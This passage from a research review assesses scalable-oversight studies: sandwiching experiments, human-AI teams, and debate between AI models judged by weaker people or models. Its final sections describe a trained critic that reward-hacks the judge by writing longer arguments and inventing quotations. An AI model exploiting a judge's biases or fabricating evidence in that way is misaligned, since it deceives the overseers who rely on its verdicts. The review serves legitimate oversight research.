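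The paper doesn't give these two people's scores with the assistant. If the assistant hadn't helped them at all, including them would reduce the average gain over unaided people from 18 to about 15 points on MMLU, and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY. The participants' lead over the assistant would probably grow, because both people were already ahead of it.

### What the two relaxations cost

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the full sandwiching protocol by letting participants talk to the model but not train it further, and by using benchmark labels instead of experts.

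Restricting people to conversation with the model weakens the study's construct validity. A person gives the final answer to every question, so their own knowledge contributes to the score, which measures the person and model as a team rather than an aligned model. Bowman and colleagues argue that success in this setting is nearly as informative as success in aligning the model itself, because developers could train a model on the team's answers. They didn't test whether such training would work.

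Replacing experts with labels limits the experiment to questions with one agreed answer, which reduces its external validity. It also leaves the performance ceiling uncertain. The 90% expert accuracy on MMLU is a guess by the test's creators, and the 93.5% on QuALITY comes from people without a time limit.

People with the assistant closed 55% of the gap between unaided people's scores and those rough expert ceilings on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. They closed 40% and 37% of the gap between the assistant's best score and the same ceilings. The lower figures are the fairer measure of what people added, because anyone with the assistant could get its score without supervising it.

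### Supervision or pooled knowledge

On QuALITY, the participants were weak supervisors mostly because they lacked time. Several asked the assistant for a quotation and then searched the text to confirm it was there. This is real supervision because they were checking the assistant's claims against a source it couldn't change. But this check isn't available to someone judging a new scientific result, who has no text to search for the answer.

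A search tool might have fixed the same weakness. Bowman and colleagues cite evidence that people couldn't reliably answer questions about a QuALITY text with only 45 seconds of access to it. This suggests that one or two keyword searches are not enough, but five minutes with a good passage finder could give a different result.

On MMLU, the participants were hardly weaker than the model and were more like peers with different knowledge. The average person and the assistant both scored 57.2%, and a vote of four unaided people slightly beat the assistant's best prompting method.

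Peers can do well by answering the questions they know and accepting the assistant's answers on the rest. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four choices on the rest. They score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 57%, which matches the unaided average. If they instead accept the assistant's answers on the rest, and 57% of those are right, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%. This matches the assisted average without anyone catching a mistake.

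The calculation probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because questions that people can't answer are likely to be harder for the assistant too. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below the actual result, so checking may have contributed more there.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the original conversations and reached a similar explanation for MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. QuALITY showed no significant difference. The MMLU pattern fits participants answering quickly when they knew the answer and turning to the assistant when they didn't. Hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the assistant was useless.

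Questioning the assistant sometimes failed. On an MMLU question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment, the participant restarted the conversation twice and put two of the options to the assistant as true-or-false questions. The assistant said that democratic leadership had been the most productive and that authoritarian leadership had not. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Restarting can't expose a mistake that the model repeats each time, only answers that change.

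Participants were often confident in wrong answers. On the 84 MMLU questions where the vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most obvious missing arm would give the same people a search engine and no language model. The control group in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a good template. It could use search engines, online textbooks and public databases, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked all known language-model tools, including AI summaries in search results. For QuALITY, the equivalent would be a tool that returns relevant passages from the text.

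*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison with 80 crowdworkers, who judged claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and 74% with an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages. The passages alone therefore gave almost the whole gain, although reading them took two and a half times as long as reading the explanation. People with the explanation did slightly worse than ChatGPT itself, which was right on 78% of the claims.

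Internet search doesn't always help novices as much as a language model does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models got about 17% of difficult biology tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. MMLU's exam questions are probably easier to look up than specialist biology, but nobody has tested novices with only internet search on Bowman and colleagues' questions.

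Another useful arm would give participants an assistant no better at the task than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 280 AI-written sentences that the team's fact-checking model was least sure about. The model judged 60.5% of them correctly, while unaided raters averaged 69.3%. Showing raters the model's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Other versions of the assistant, including those that added the model's reasoning and verdict, did not significantly improve accuracy.

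An assistant can therefore help people who are better at the task than it is by finding evidence for them. If a weak assistant produced most of the gain in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, we would learn little from the result about supervising a stronger model. The benefit may also depend on the raters' inexperience. In a later round, when they had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and a version that included the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

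The easiest comparison to add needs no extra participants. People would answer each question and state their confidence before opening the chat. Researchers could then calculate what each participant would have scored by keeping their confident answers and using the assistant's answers for the rest. Researchers can't do this with Bowman and colleagues' data because people answered different questions with and without the assistant.

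### When people defer to a capable assistant

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, including on questions people would have got right alone. Average accuracy can be high despite over-reliance, because deferring gives the right answer whenever the assistant is right. On claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly, people in Si and colleagues' experiment were right 35% of the time with its explanations, 49% without help, and 54% with the Wikipedia passages.

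Recchia and colleagues designed two studies in which people couldn't rely much on their own knowledge. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. The model was right on 75% of them, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without web access. Recchia and colleagues taught them the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. The model's original answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in total, and people got only 72 of these right, compared with about 96 expected by chance.

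In 40 of the 72 successes, participants found contradictions in the assistant's replies, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or did both. In another 20, the assistant supported the correct answer this time. Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

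The second study allowed web research, which should have made checking easier. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work on 48 questions each. Participants read GPT-4's answer and argument, then researched the question for about 20 minutes. Half also got a checklist written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the checklist and 74% without it. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people may have trusted the conclusion more whenever they confirmed any part of the argument.

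A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and also averaged 73%. This group is close to the search arm missing from the main study, and its average suggests that GPT-4 added little beyond saving time. But the researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and scores varied so much that the average has a standard error of almost 4 points. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

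These studies differ from the 2022 experiment in more than the participants' knowledge. People in the first study had only four questions and no feedback, while Bowman and colleagues' participants had 100, with feedback on each. Practice may explain part of the difference in results.

People using a capable assistant can also score far lower than the assistant would alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. Three language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, fewer than a control group that used ordinary sources such as web search. Users often left out symptoms, and they didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

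The benefit of pooling knowledge also shrinks as models improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions from nine sources, including QuALITY. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, and the study was too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

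*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more favorable results. People reviewing court cases with an assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. Human supervision can work, but a team's average score isn't enough to show that it does. Researchers also need to report how people do on the questions the assistant gets wrong, with and without its help.

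### Verdict

The claim that people did better with the assistant than alone still holds. This is an inference from the published design, because nobody has repeated the experiment without revealing the answers. But the average gains of 18 and 28 points are much larger than the improvement measured during the work, and they would still be substantial if the two excluded people were counted as having gained nothing.

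The claim that non-experts supervised a stronger model is untested. On MMLU, the assistant was barely stronger than the participants. Teams of a participant and the assistant scored 10 points higher than the assistant alone, but pooled knowledge could explain that whole gap. On QuALITY, participants did check the assistant against the text, but no group used a search tool instead of the assistant, so we can't tell how much of the gain required a language model. Recchia and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the teams would still beat the assistant on questions where people know little and the assistant is usually right.

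## Debate about a text the judge cannot read

The non-experts in the 2022 sandwiching study had to catch the chat assistant's mistakes themselves. Debate gives part of that job to a second model. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. A judge who would have missed a flaw in an answer may still recognize it when the opposing model points it out.

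*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge names a winner, and training rewards that model. In one example about where to go on vacation, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, not everything there is to know about both places.

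The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A debate about a question q then has the form

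∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a reply (x₂), and so on until H accepts her answer. H alone can settle only the problems it can solve in polynomial time, but with perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

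Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must also be wrong. Bob picks a half he says is wrong, and Alice splits it again. After about 40 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

In this example, the judge can check the last step without help. When the deciding fact is in material too large for the judge to take in, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it. They add that debate works only if those parts can't be faked.

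Their experiment with handwritten digits met this condition. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed it showed different digits, and took turns revealing real pixels. The judge recognized 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. The comparison is not exact, because the judge had to choose between only two digits in the debate, although the liar could use whichever wrong digit worked best. The debaters made no arguments beyond naming a digit, so the gain came from the choice of real pixels and the narrower set of answers.

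*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether lying would still be harder than telling the truth when statements are not easy to fact-check. The best-known debate experiment with language models doesn't answer this question, because its judge could rely on quotations that had been checked.

### The hidden-story experiment

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, staged debates about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The stories and questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a story and argued for different answers. Each copy wrote up to 150 words per round for three rounds, so the judge read at most 900 words.

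The baseline was consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The consultant answered questions between rounds and could write 300 words per round, which kept the total length the same as in debate.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
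| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | Not tested | 92.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and the other human figures come from 47, so the 28-point gain is approximate. If the accuracy of the judge that reads the story is taken as the upper limit, debate closes (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%, of the model judge's gap, and consultancy about 13%.

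These judges were weaker than the debaters mainly in their access to information. The model judge in the table was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters. The human judges were fluent English speakers, recruited for their reasoning skills, who could presumably have answered most of the questions after reading the stories. Irving and colleagues had suggested this kind of experiment, in which the debaters know more than the judge, as a substitute for one in which they think better. It fairly imitates a supervisor who lacks time or access, but not one who couldn't follow the material.

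The 92.5% is also a helper-alone baseline. Someone who trusted the model would get better results by letting it read the story and answer than by holding a debate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the direct answer. Assigning half the consultants the wrong answer simulates those cases.

### The quotation tool

Debaters put quotations from the story between tags, and a program compared each one with the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotes.

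This tool doesn't need an answer key, and Khan and colleagues disclose it prominently, so it is not a hidden helper. But it does give the judge evidence it can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. They limit their results to debates where debaters can provide verified evidence.

Whether the tool passes the test for legitimate help depends on the task. Someone who can't read a million lines of code could still use a program to confirm that a quoted line is there. For an open scientific question, the tool would have only background material to check.

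In an appendix, Khan and colleagues test removing either the quotes or the arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with both, and much higher still with quotes alone. The order was the same for debate and consultancy. Adding arguments to the quotes therefore made the judge less accurate, and Khan and colleagues say this is because free text helps the side with the wrong answer to persuade. They kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find them more natural to read and they are closer to how people use language models.

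### Other help in the design

For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. This selector couldn't see the story and didn't use gold labels. It picked drafts for both sides, so it didn't supply the correct answers. But it was the same model as the judge in the table, so the arguments were tailored to that judge. When GPT-4-Base picked the drafts instead, the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues say they matched selector and judge to maximize accuracy, so gold labels influenced that choice. Tailoring to GPT-4-Turbo can't explain why human judges also did well.

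Gold labels had a larger role in building the questions. Khan and colleagues cut each QuALITY question from four possible answers to two: the correct one and the best distractor, which is the wrong answer that careful readers found most tempting. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had answered correctly.

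One of the two answers was therefore always correct, and the story always contained enough evidence to show which one. Nobody could guarantee either condition for a question that no person can answer. The guarantee also helps debate more than consultancy, because every debate includes an advocate for the right answer, but only half of the consultancies do.

Khan and colleagues revised the judge's prompt several times. With the early versions, the judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. They tested prompts on 150 questions by removing the verified marks from one side's quotes and measuring how accuracy changed. They needed gold labels to know which side was correct. They don't report how many prompts they tried or whether these questions overlapped with the test questions.

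Prompt tuning probably explains little of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judge. The final prompts gave the same instructions about quotes in both conditions, and human judges, who didn't depend on those prompts, also did better with debate. Researchers without an answer key could run a similar check by testing whether a debater wins less often when the verified marks are removed from its quotes.

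The debaters' earlier training may matter more. Developers train commercial chat models to be honest, and some debaters conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. After a concession, the judge can pick the right answer without good judgment. Khan and colleagues reworded the prompts to make concessions rarer, but they leave open whether debate would work with models willing to deceive.

### Safeguards against tuning on the answers

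Khan and colleagues kept gold labels out of most other choices. They tuned the debaters' prompts to win more debates, not to make the judge more accurate. Each debater argued both sides of a question, so the researchers could measure its persuasiveness without knowing which side was right. They also gave both sides the same prompt. Accuracy had been higher when they used separate prompts and gave the wrong side tips on deception, but usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer.

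One experiment tested whether persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth. It rated 20 versions of the debaters on 291 questions and measured the judge's accuracy on 400 others. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This was also true when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, although neither model had picked the debaters' drafts. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate.

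The human judges learned the task on easier questions about magazine articles, where they saw the correct answers, but they got no such feedback on the hard questions about stories. Khan and colleagues cut the group from 30 judges to 21 based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They looked at accuracy only afterwards, and found that it would have ranked the judges similarly. This is a better procedure than the one in the 2022 sandwiching study, which showed participants the correct answer after every question.

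The researchers ran seven smaller human experiments before the final one and adjusted the design between them, so they could have tuned it to raise human accuracy. But each experiment used new questions. Judges who only read a finished debate were between 86% and 92% accurate in every experiment, so choosing a design that happened to score well could have raised their accuracy only slightly.

### Other debates about hidden or barely read passages

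Two studies from 2022 had already compared quotes with arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story, too little time to read it. In the first condition, workers had only the story. The second added snippets that writers had selected to support each answer, and the third also added the writers' arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best distractor. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

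Neither arguments nor counter-arguments had a significant effect in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges could abstain and had up to five minutes per judgment. Under the scoring scheme that did less to discourage guessing, judges who saw only snippets were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time.

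Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges and used people as debaters, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The debaters could support their claims with certified quotes. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference. The comparison is less well controlled than the later one because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began and showed judges the correct answer after each session.

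The human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the debaters (402 characters compared with 362), but their judges did worse, so the amount of verified text can't explain debate's lead in this study. In a debate, the opponent can quote a decisive passage that a dishonest consultant could leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

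Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories partly so that judges would start without strong opinions, which also limits what hidden-passage debates can show. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also beat consultancy among people with existing views on COVID-19.

Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update from Anthropic also covered debates about QuALITY stories. Khan and colleagues write that the debaters had a single turn, that the work focused on training them by reinforcement learning, and that there were no human judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that earlier attempts at such training, including this one, had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

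Arnesen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to win debates against itself, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The training needed no gold labels. The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, so it was probably more capable than the debaters in every way except that it could not read the story.

They also introduced a fairer baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's case. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge reading both sides, and rebuttal added much less.

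### Better judgment or verified evidence

Most of these results suggest that debate helped by giving the judge verified evidence. Removing the arguments improved the model judge's accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and arguments did not significantly help people in the studies by Parrish and colleagues. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the finished debate, and model judges were less accurate when they could ask questions.

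Extra rounds also did not help the model judges, whose accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. In the first round, neither debater has seen the other's argument, so neither can rebut it.

Quotes also complicate the link between persuasion and truth. Debaters that selected their arguments from more drafts used more verified quotes on average, so their higher ratings may partly reflect better use of evidence. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotes. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes.

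Accuracy still depended on the judge as well as the evidence in the transcript, since GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than weaker model judges on identical transcripts. Human judges also had some sense of when to doubt their decisions. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%.

Competition between the debaters probably helped too, because each had a reason to find passages the other would prefer to omit. The quotes-only version also had two opposing sides, so it doesn't show how well a neutral search tool would have worked. A better control would have the same model, with no assigned side, quote the passages most relevant to both answers within the same word limit. If judges did equally well with those passages, debate would add little when the model is honest, though an opponent could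 still help if the model tried to mislead the judge.

### A small replication and a dispute over the abstract

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* describes Fleming's run of the published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no choice between drafts. The judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% with debate, and 85% when it read the story. Fleming gives the average for consultancy as 57.5%, but the judge was right on 39 of 40 questions when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 13 of 40 when it argued for the incorrect one, which averages 65%.

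With the corrected figure, debate leads by 17.5 points, with a standard error of about 7 if the results are independent. The replication suggests that the basic result doesn't depend on choosing the best of 16 drafts. It can't separate the effect of debate from that of the quotation tool, because it used the original code and so presumably the same tool.

When the researchers announced the paper online, one reader objected that the abstract made debate sound helpful in general. The reader wanted the abstract to specify that the result came from QuALITY, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges, and suggested mentioning the negative results in the main text. The researchers agreed that hidden-passage debate is a narrow test, promised to add caveats, and pointed to an appendix on their failed attempts with other tasks. The published abstract names QuALITY and describes the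 judges as lacking information but "otherwise as capable". Another reader wanted the title to say that debate "led" to more truthful answers, which would limit the claim to these experiments, but the title still uses "leads".

### Verdict

The evidence still supports the claim that debate beats one-sided advice about a hidden text, provided the judge has verified quotes. Khan and colleagues found this with human and model judges, Michael and colleagues found it with human debaters, and Fleming found it again in a small replication. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate also beats reading a separate case for each answer, but by a smaller margin. Nobody has run that comparison with Khan and colleagues' human judges.

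GPT-4-Turbo judged much better with quotes alone than when it also saw the debaters' arguments. The same study did not test whether the arguments helped its human judges, but the results of Parrish and colleagues give little reason to expect a large benefit.

The headline result also does not test whether a less capable judge can supervise more capable debaters, because the model judge differed from the debaters only in what it could read. A test would need a judge who sees the whole task and still finds it harder than the debaters do. Khan and colleagues' early attempts at debate in that setting brought no improvement.

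## Debate when the judge sees the whole task

In hidden-passage debates, part of the judge's improvement came from text only the debaters could read. A judge who sees everything the debaters see can benefit only from their arguments.

### The 2024 results

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. The judge couldn't see a source article in three of the tasks, but saw everything in the other six. Five of these six used only text (exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science), and the sixth added images. Every question had two possible answers, one correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

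Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge answering without help is a harder baseline. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. Debate also made no significant difference on the image task.

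Kenton and colleagues read 12 formal-logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The researchers suspect that models trained mainly to answer questions directly have had little practice at judging debates.

In some debates, one debater argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges rejected it much more often than they rejected a consultant's wrong answer, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often.

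### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further by letting both participants choose their positions. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution with no critic. This baseline is fairer than the one from 2024 because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

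In every condition, the judge could read the full problem and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solution must match a hidden grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. Each is

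F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one that it accepts, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. For wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that it accepts. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 74%, even though it never rejects a wrong solution. Its F1 is 148/174, or 0.85, for correct solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

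In the table below, a gain of one point is 0.01 of macro-F1, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
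| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The three large gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. This kind of improvement is more useful if the verdicts will serve as training rewards, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning.

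The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example independently. Removing these instructions and two related ones raised the consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed the debate score, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate. They didn't rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the two puzzle gains could also be partly due to the original prompt lowering the consultancy score.

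### When the critic helped

Debate helped when the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning to measure how often judges did their own checking. In the three pairings that gained, judges did so in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after a full debate. In the other two, a critic made the judge check less. The rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Nobody has compared these labels with a human reviewer's, but the 51-point drop for gpt-oss-20B is hard to attribute to careless labeling.

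On one programming problem, the gpt-oss judge did not check the critic's objection against the code. The critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was 0. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no such special case, and the judge accepted the wrong solution with 99% confidence.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of questions, and macro-F1 didn't measurably change. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain, because on the larger Qwen pairing, a second consultant with its own solution added only 2.1 points, which was not significant.

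Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. They also say they can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from general differences in capability. In every pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it isn't clear whether either alone would be enough.

The suggestion to measure the critic's advantage on a small labeled sample before relying on debate is sensible, but it requires gold labels. For tasks that nobody can grade, the sample would have to come from easier tasks, and the critic's advantage may not carry over.

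### The critic's score without the judge

The critic is the helper in this experiment, so the helper-alone baseline is the critic's own verdict on each solution. Elasky and colleagues published enough detail to make a comparison with this baseline. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Judge sees only the solution | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Critic alone |
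|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 21.7 | 19.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 24.2 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 16.7 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 23.7 |

In the first row, debate nearly halves the judge's errors, but copying the critic's answers would have led to about 14 fewer mistakes on the 976 problems. On the puzzles, the judge made one fewer mistake than the critic in the Gemini pairing (10 against 11) and three fewer in the Opus pairing (23 against 26). These differences are too small to mean much.

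Macro-F1, calculated from the same published figures, supports the same conclusion. The critic scores about 0.86, 0.90 and 0.74 in the first three rows, and the judge after debate scores 0.83, 0.91 and 0.77. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as importing the critic's signal, which seems right, and there is no measurable sign that the judges improved it.

Changing the judge had little effect on scores after debate either. On the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues tried two judges, one of them the same size as the critic, with two prompts each. Judges that saw only the solution scored from 0.66 to 0.80. After debate, all four combinations scored between 0.83 and 0.85, close to the critic's 0.86. With the larger judge, debate's gain over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points under the original prompt and to a non-significant 1.9 under the simpler one.

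These totals don't prove that the judges copied the critic on every question, because a judge could correct some of the critic's mistakes and add as many of its own. Counting the questions on which judge and critic disagreed, and how often each was right, would settle this. Debate neither raised nor lowered the gpt-oss judge's accuracy, even though the critic was less accurate than the judge.

### Why the critic's honesty matters

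A good reply to this comparison is that the critic passes the test for legitimate help. It is openly part of the method, and because it is a copy of the model under supervision, it would still be available if nobody knew the right answers. Debate is meant to bring out what the strong model knows in a form that a weaker judge can use, so it succeeds when the judge becomes as accurate as the critic.

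This reply succeeds only if the judge's verdicts stay accurate even when the critic could gain by misleading it. That requires either an honest critic or a judge that catches the critic's false claims. If developers knew the critic was honest, they could use its verdicts directly and wouldn't need a judge, so the case for having a judge depends on its ability to catch false claims.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues hardly tests this ability. Their prompt for the programming problems described a collaborative review that both participants could win, and told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution. The critics still made mistakes, but the prompt gave them no incentive to deceive.

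In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker judge, which saw the whole problem, assigned the rewards. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

The critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. Its messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded. A critic that is honest in an experiment without training may therefore not stay honest once developers reward it for winning. When the researchers deliberately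 weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.

Even so, the word-limited critic improved training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge worked without a critic and 77.3% when gold labels supplied the rewards. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap between the no-critic and gold-label results. If the baseline is instead the judge's own accuracy on the problems, 66.7%, PGR is about 0.76 with the critic and 0.56 without, so the critic adds about 0.2.

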